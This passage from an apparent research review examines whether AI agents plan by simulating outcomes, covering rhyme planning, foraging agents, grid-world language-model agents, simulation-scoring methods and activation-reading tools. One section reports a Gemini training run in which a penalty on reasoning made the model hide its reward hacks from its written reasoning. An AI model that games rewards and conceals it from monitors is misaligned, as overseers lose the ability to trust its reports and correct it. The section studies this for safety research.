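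Chaining would require the model to represent intermediate words and derive later ones from them before writing any. No one has shown that Haiku represents "starving" at the line break, or that it derives "rabbit" from such a word. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output token contains about the rest of its output. In models trained on an artificial grammar, this information was mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths had much more about later ones. The path-finding result could come from either a chain of imagined steps or a stored path.

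The evidence for manipulability is mixed. Changing Haiku's target changed the words leading up to it in a coherent way, which would not happen if the model were reciting a stored line. However, those words were steps the model actually wrote, not imagined ones, and it could consult the new target before each one. (A model that writes out its reasoning could try several lines there first, but these experiments examined what it does without writing anything down.)

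Use in choice has a causal part and a comparative part, and Haiku clearly satisfies only the causal one, since the target word it represents affects what it writes. It also represents two candidate words at the line break, which is necessary for comparing them. But it may have chosen "rabbit" only because the word is associated with carrots. Nothing shows that the model considered the line each word would lead to and chose the word whose line it preferred.

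An experimenter could look for such a comparison by changing how easily the model can write a line that leads to each word. Suppose the prompt asks for a second line without "a" or "the". A line can easily end in "out of habit", but one that ends in "rabbit" usually needs an article. If the model works out what each ending would require, the "rabbit" features should weaken relative to the "habit" features at the line break, before it writes any of the second line. If it ranks the candidates only by sound and topic, the rule should make no difference until the model needs the article. As a control, the experimenter could ban two equally common words that neither ending needs, to test whether any restriction has the same effect.

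## Foraging agents and language-model agents in grid worlds

A line of verse can continue in many ways, so it is hard to check what a language model expects each word to lead to. Checking an agent's expectations is easier in a grid world, because the experimenter knows where every move leads. Of the two main agents in this section, one sees only its immediate surroundings and has to remember the rest, while the other is a language model that can read the whole grid in its prompt.

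### Foraging from memory

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees a window of 9 by 11 squares around itself. Lakes provide unlimited water, and cows provide food, but an agent that eats all the cows in one place has to look elsewhere and come back later. Predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent also has to sleep, and it can't move while asleep.

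At each step, the reward depends on whether four levels are above 5, which is half their maximum:

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The sign is 1 for a level above 5 and −1 for a level below 5. An agent with all four levels above 5 gets 0.5 per step, and an agent that is hungry but otherwise well gets 0.3. The reward has no term for maps or routes.

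The network has 512 recurrent units and learned by a model-free method over 3 billion steps. In the main version, the researchers also trained it to output its position relative to its starting point. They then froze the weights and tested the agents in new arenas.

The agents first explored in widening loops around the start, then went back to food they had already found, often by direct routes. Agents without recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died sooner. Across 7,978 decisions about which patch of food to revisit, five agents mostly favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators, but this effect was much smaller.

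### Where the agent has been and will be

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to estimate the agent's past and future positions from its hidden state. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The researchers take this as evidence of long-range memory and planning.

The evidence for planning is weak because the chance baseline, the agent's average displacement, is easy to beat. The agents often returned to their starting point, so a decoder with access only to an agent's present position could predict that an agent far to the east would later be further west. The agents also slept on about 26 per cent of steps, and a sleeping agent does not move. A fairer test would compare the decoder with a second one given the agent's present position and recent movements, much as Bush and colleagues compared their Sokoban probes with probes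 on the raw board.

The decoders' accuracy also fell to chance when the researchers trained agents without the position-reporting task. These agents did worse in large arenas, but not in small ones, and moved much like the agents trained with the task. The decodable position therefore seems to help over long distances, while much of the behaviour that looks like planning seems to occur without it. The agents trained without the task might still store their position in a form that a linear decoder can't read.

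Earlier work had found maps in agents that received no such training. In 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained "blind" agents, which sensed only their own movement, to reach given coordinates in buildings. The agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in new buildings and took shortcuts. The researchers could also decode maps from the agents' memory. A recurrent network can thus learn a map simply because navigation requires one.

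Memory and a map would be enough to explain the foraging results. An agent could store the direction of each patch and a score that rises with the number of cows and falls with the time since its last visit, then walk towards the patch with the highest score. This agent would return to food by direct routes and choose between patches as the trained agents did, without predicting what would happen on the way. It would meet the decoupling condition because it represents patches that are out of sight, but it would still be a reactive policy with a memory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not alter the hidden state, so they could not test whether changing one represented position affects later ones.

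A detour could distinguish an agent that simulates possible actions from one that only reacts. Suppose a wall stands between the agent and the best patch, and the agent has walked along the wall before but can't see it now. An agent that follows a stored direction will head straight for the patch until the wall comes into view, while one that works out its route in advance should set off towards the end of the wall. An agent using a map with stored routes could make the same detour, so the test would need a combination of wall and patch positions that the agent had never faced when setting out.

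### A blurred map in a language model

Memory is less important for the agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first used grids that hid most squares until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they were studying, retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and so did the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. The models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step. The researchers therefore switched to grids that the model could see in full.

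These grids had 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open rooms to mazes. Before each move, GPT-OSS-20B received the current grid as text, wrote some reasoning and chose a direction. On average, about 87 per cent of its moves were on a shortest path. This share fell from 97 per cent in the smallest grids to 79 per cent in the largest.

One variant had a key but no door. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the shortest path took it towards the key. An agent that predicted what the key would achieve should have ignored it. However, the model may have treated the key as worth having in itself, as keys often are in games, so the detours don't show whether it predicted anything.

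To decode the model's map, the researchers took its activations at three formatting tokens just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. In grids of 11 by 11, a small nonlinear network classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with only 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The probe's best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

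This is a map of the present state, which was already fully in the prompt, so it would not count as a learned world model under Li and colleagues' definition. But the result does show that the model gathers a rough version of the whole grid in one place before it reasons about a move.

### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent can make a bad move because its internal map of the grid is wrong or because it uses a good map badly. Suppose the goal is two squares to the right, but the agent represents it as two squares to the left and moves left. The move looks aimless when judged against the true grid, but it is correct on the agent's map. Another agent with the same faulty map might move right out of habit and score well against the true grid, even though it ignored its map. Comparing an agent's actions with its own map is therefore a better test of whether it uses that map to pursue a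 goal.

Arghal and colleagues computed the shortest paths on each decoded map and found that 82.5 per cent of the model's moves fitted them, on average. This is lower than the 87 per cent that fitted the true grid. Most of the agreement is uninformative in any case, because the two maps usually recommend the same move. The cases that matter are those where a move fits only one map, and their shares can be calculated from the researchers' figures:

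| Grid size | Fits both maps | Fits only the true grid | Fits only the decoded map | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 89% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 15 by 15 | 66% | 13% | 13% | 8% |

In the smallest grids, moves that fitted only one of the two maps, the decoded map or the true grid, nearly always fitted the true grid. The decoded map was probably a poor copy of the information the model acted on. This is a problem for any test of this kind, because the experimenter judges the agent against a map that the probe may have decoded wrongly. The model could also reread the grid while it reasoned, after the researchers had taken the activations for the probe.

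In the largest grids, the decoded map did as well as the true one. Across all sizes, an average of 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of direction. This is plausible, but many mistakes would fit a faulty map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them lead towards the goal. A useful control would be to shift the goal on the true grid at random, by distances similar to the probe's errors, and count how many of the wrong moves would be right on that map.

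The decoded map also failed a causal test. The researchers paired grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the correct move, and patched activations from one grid into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probe could decode the map. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens for the grid itself or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so it provides little evidence about the decoded map. The model may spread the map over many layers, or it may not use the copy the probe decodes.

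### What changes during reasoning

When the researchers repeated the decoding after the model had finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, and the locations of the agent and the goal became harder to recover. But the probes' average error in estimating the distance to the goal fell slightly, from 3.16 to 2.67 steps for the nonlinear probe.

Another decoder looked for the model's next ten moves. It had to predict all of them at once, so that it couldn't use its own first predictions to guess the later ones. The table shows how often the best decoder got every move right up to a given point:

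| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The next move became easier to decode after reasoning, while longer sequences of moves became harder. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the immediate action. That would make sense for an agent that chooses one move at a time and sees the grid again before the next. The model may also rely partly on its written reasoning, which it can reread instead of keeping everything in one set of activations.

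These results don't establish that the model had a plan of several moves. Random guessing is a weak comparison, because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line, and a decoder would easily beat it using only the rough direction of the goal. The decoder might also have computed a route from the blurred map. The researchers argue against this because a larger decoder did no better, but with only 3,000 training routes, a larger decoder may have learned less reliably. They could test whether the decoder computed the route by giving the same decoder the blurred map instead of the activations.

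### Imagined branches in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can also simulate possible actions in its text. It can write that going left would lead to a corridor that ends at a wall, and that it should therefore go right. These imagined branches are mixed in with the rest of the computation, unlike the rollouts built into Jensen and colleagues' maze network, so researchers need a way to find them in the text.

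*Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of how accurately an agent predicts the results of its planned actions. One language model extracts the final plan from the agent's reasoning, along with the agent's description of the state each action would lead to. The researchers carry out the plan in the real environment, and another language model compares the imagined states with the real ones and gives a score from 0 to 1, with 1 for an agent that predicts every result correctly.

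They also trained agents to write such branches. From a given state, a program tried several action sequences in the real environment and estimated how good each result was. A language model summarised the sequences and combined them into one piece of reasoning that ended with a choice. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to write similar reasoning without access to the program. The researchers call this method ReSim.

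In a later stage, called Dyna-GRPO, the agent wrote a plan, saw what the plan led to in the environment and rewrote its reasoning. Training on the successful rewrites was meant to improve its predictions. The researchers tested the agents on small Sokoban levels with one box and on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks:

| Agent | Sokoban: solved | Sokoban: simulation score | ALFWorld: solved | ALFWorld: simulation score |
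|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model | 96.6% | 0.93 | 62.5% | 0.36 |
| Small model trained on R1's reasoning | 72.5% | 0.61 | 59.4% | 0.34 |
| Small model trained on ReSim | 71.9% | 0.62 | 78.9% | 0.37 |
| The same, with ordinary reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 0.62 | 87.0% | 0.38 |
| The same, with Dyna-GRPO instead | 82.5% | 0.67 | 92.5% | 0.43 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that better simulation goes with better performance. Within each agent's attempts, accurate predictions tended to accompany success, but an easy task makes both more likely. Comparisons between agents support their conclusion less well. In ALFWorld, training on ReSim instead of R1's reasoning raised the success rate by almost 20 percentage points but the simulation score by only 0.03. Ordinary reinforcement learning added another 8 points to the success rate and hardly changed the simulation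 score. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than more accurate imagined states, such as better habits for searching a house.

A high score is still evidence of action dependence and chaining in the text, because the agent has to correctly describe the results of a series of actions. But the measure covers only the plan the agent chose and, like the Sokoban probes, leaves out rejected branches. A program could supply the missing outcomes here too.

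Another approach is to have the agent write its plans in a fixed format. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, define a plan as an alternating series of states and actions:

(ŝ₀, a₀, ŝ₁, a₁, ŝ₂, …)

Here ŝ₀ is the agent's summary of the present situation, and each later ŝ is the state the agent predicts will follow the preceding action. This format makes branches easy to find. Reinforcement learning made the agent plan 22.8 per cent further ahead but only slightly more often. However, a longer plan in the right format isn't necessarily more accurate.

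To create the training examples for the main version, Deng and colleagues asked an annotating model to reconstruct the plans of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, from its reasoning. According to their formula, the annotator received the whole record, including what happened after each decision, so it could have filled in a "predicted" state that DeepSeek-V3.2 never predicted. This may not matter for training a useful agent, but an experimenter who wants to measure simulation in existing text should show the annotator only what the agent wrote before it acted.

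### Would editing a branch change the action?

Neither study altered a branch to see whether the agent would act differently. A model may write out several options after it has in effect already chosen one, in which case the branches would be accurate without influencing the action. GPT-OSS-20B's next move became easier to decode after reasoning, which suggests that reasoning helps settle the choice. However, the choice could also have been present earlier in a form the decoder missed.

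In the ring maze, an agent at square 1 might write that going east leads through 2 and 3 to the exit for 7 points, and then start on the southern route with "south to 8". An experimenter could change this to "south to 5" and let the agent continue. Square 5 is next to the exit, so an agent that works from the imagined square should write that the exit is one move away. This route would take two moves and score 8 points, so the agent should now choose south. Editing a branch that the agent would have rejected tests chaining, manipulability and use in choice together.

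Editing the verdict would be less informative, as editing the scores was in the original maze programs, because almost any model will tend to follow a verdict it reads in its own reasoning. As a control, the experimenter could change a detail of the same length that doesn't affect the route. The experimenter should also delete the whole southern branch in some runs. If neither editing nor deleting the southern branch changes how often the agent goes east, the agent probably didn't need that branch to choose.

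A good model might correct the 5 back to an 8, since the maze is in its prompt. This would show that it checks its imagined states against the maze, which is some evidence for simulation, but it wouldn't show whether the branch affects the choice. The experiment would work better where the agent can't look up the right answer, for example when it has to predict the result of an action from earlier experience.

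A successful edit to the text shows that the model can continue from a written state and act on the result, because the altered text becomes part of its input. It doesn't show whether the model does anything similar without writing. Edits to hidden activations don't have this limit.

### A simulator offered as a tool

An agent can also get imagined outcomes from an external simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that process both text and images access to one. Before acting, a model could try an action in the simulator and see the result without affecting the real environment. In the four tasks that involved acting, including Sokoban and a game of crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Its predictions were always right, so failures had to come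 from how the models used it.

The table shows five of the nine models. Usage is the share of attempts in which a model called the simulator at least once:

| Model | Usage | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Over 99% | 35% | 27% |

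Most models did slightly worse with the simulator, and Llama-4-Maverick, which used it almost every time, did much worse. When the researchers required models to use it, average performance fell further in every task. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5, whose success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77 to 89 per cent. Looking ahead should help most in that kind of task, because one wrong step ends the game.

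According to Qian and colleagues, the models had trouble deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. Some kept simulating without making progress. In separate tasks that involved questions about images, models often used a simulator to confirm a guess they had already made instead of comparing it with alternatives. Success also fell as the number of simulator calls rose, but this may be because models make more calls when a problem is hard.

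The procedure's design may account for part of the difficulty. Each query started from the real current state, not from the last simulated one, so a model could look several moves ahead only by sending a series of actions at once. The published procedure thus provided action dependence automatically but made chaining harder.

The results show that models don't always use correct predictions when choosing actions, even when they have access to them. They are weaker evidence about whether these models simulate internally, because a model that can already predict the result of a move has little need for the simulator. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, and much more capable models have since replaced those tested. The ability to use predictions seems partly learnable, since training one small model on 531 successful examples made it use the simulator more and slightly improved its results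 on familiar tasks, though not on unfamiliar ones.

### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

Any test based on written branches assumes that the agent writes down the options it considers, but training can make this less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

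Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

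A shortcut missing from the text may therefore still have influenced the action. The model might have predicted the shortcut's result in its activations, or training might have given it a habit of taking shortcuts without predicting their results. The text doesn't show which. At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks, so it remained informative. But an experimenter who counted written branches would have underestimated how many options affected the model's behaviour.

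### Reading activations to predict the effect of a changed prompt

If the text is incomplete, tools that read activations might supply what is missing. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such tools help predict what a model would do in a slightly different situation. The paper's system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. It generates 30 responses to each version of the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

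In one case, the model Gemma made a mistake in a program that used random numbers. The suggested explanation was that the parameter names "min" and "max" had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake, and CHIVE could check this by running the edited prompt.

The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools to read the first model's activations. One was a natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool that had described a planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. This was true for two target models and three families of predicting models, even when the researchers tried to get better use out of the tools.

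The tools sometimes helped. In the random-number case, the autoencoder's description was that the model was probably generating an integer between "min" and "max", which pointed to the right cause. In other cases, the descriptions missed the cause or were misleading. They usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never how one led to the other, so the predicting model still had to guess whether the connection was causal.

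Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and that the tools may be more useful for complex ones, such as deliberate deception. The tools in this test only read activations, and the negative result counts against treating a decoded description of a plan as evidence of what the agent would have done if the plan had been different. The result does not apply to experiments that alter activations and measure the effect. Steering with the same kind of autoencoder, for example, did change the rhymes Claude wrote.

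Training models on CHIVE's results was more successful. Two Qwen models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and they also improved on a type of edit absent from their training, the removal of a hint about the right answer. A model could make such predictions by simulating its own response to the edited prompt, or it could have learned which kinds of edits usually matter. To tell these apart, an experimenter could ask the trained model to predict the behaviour of a different model that responds to hints in the opposite way. If it uses general rules about edits, it would give the same answers for both models, whereas predictions based on its own processing should be accurate only for itself.
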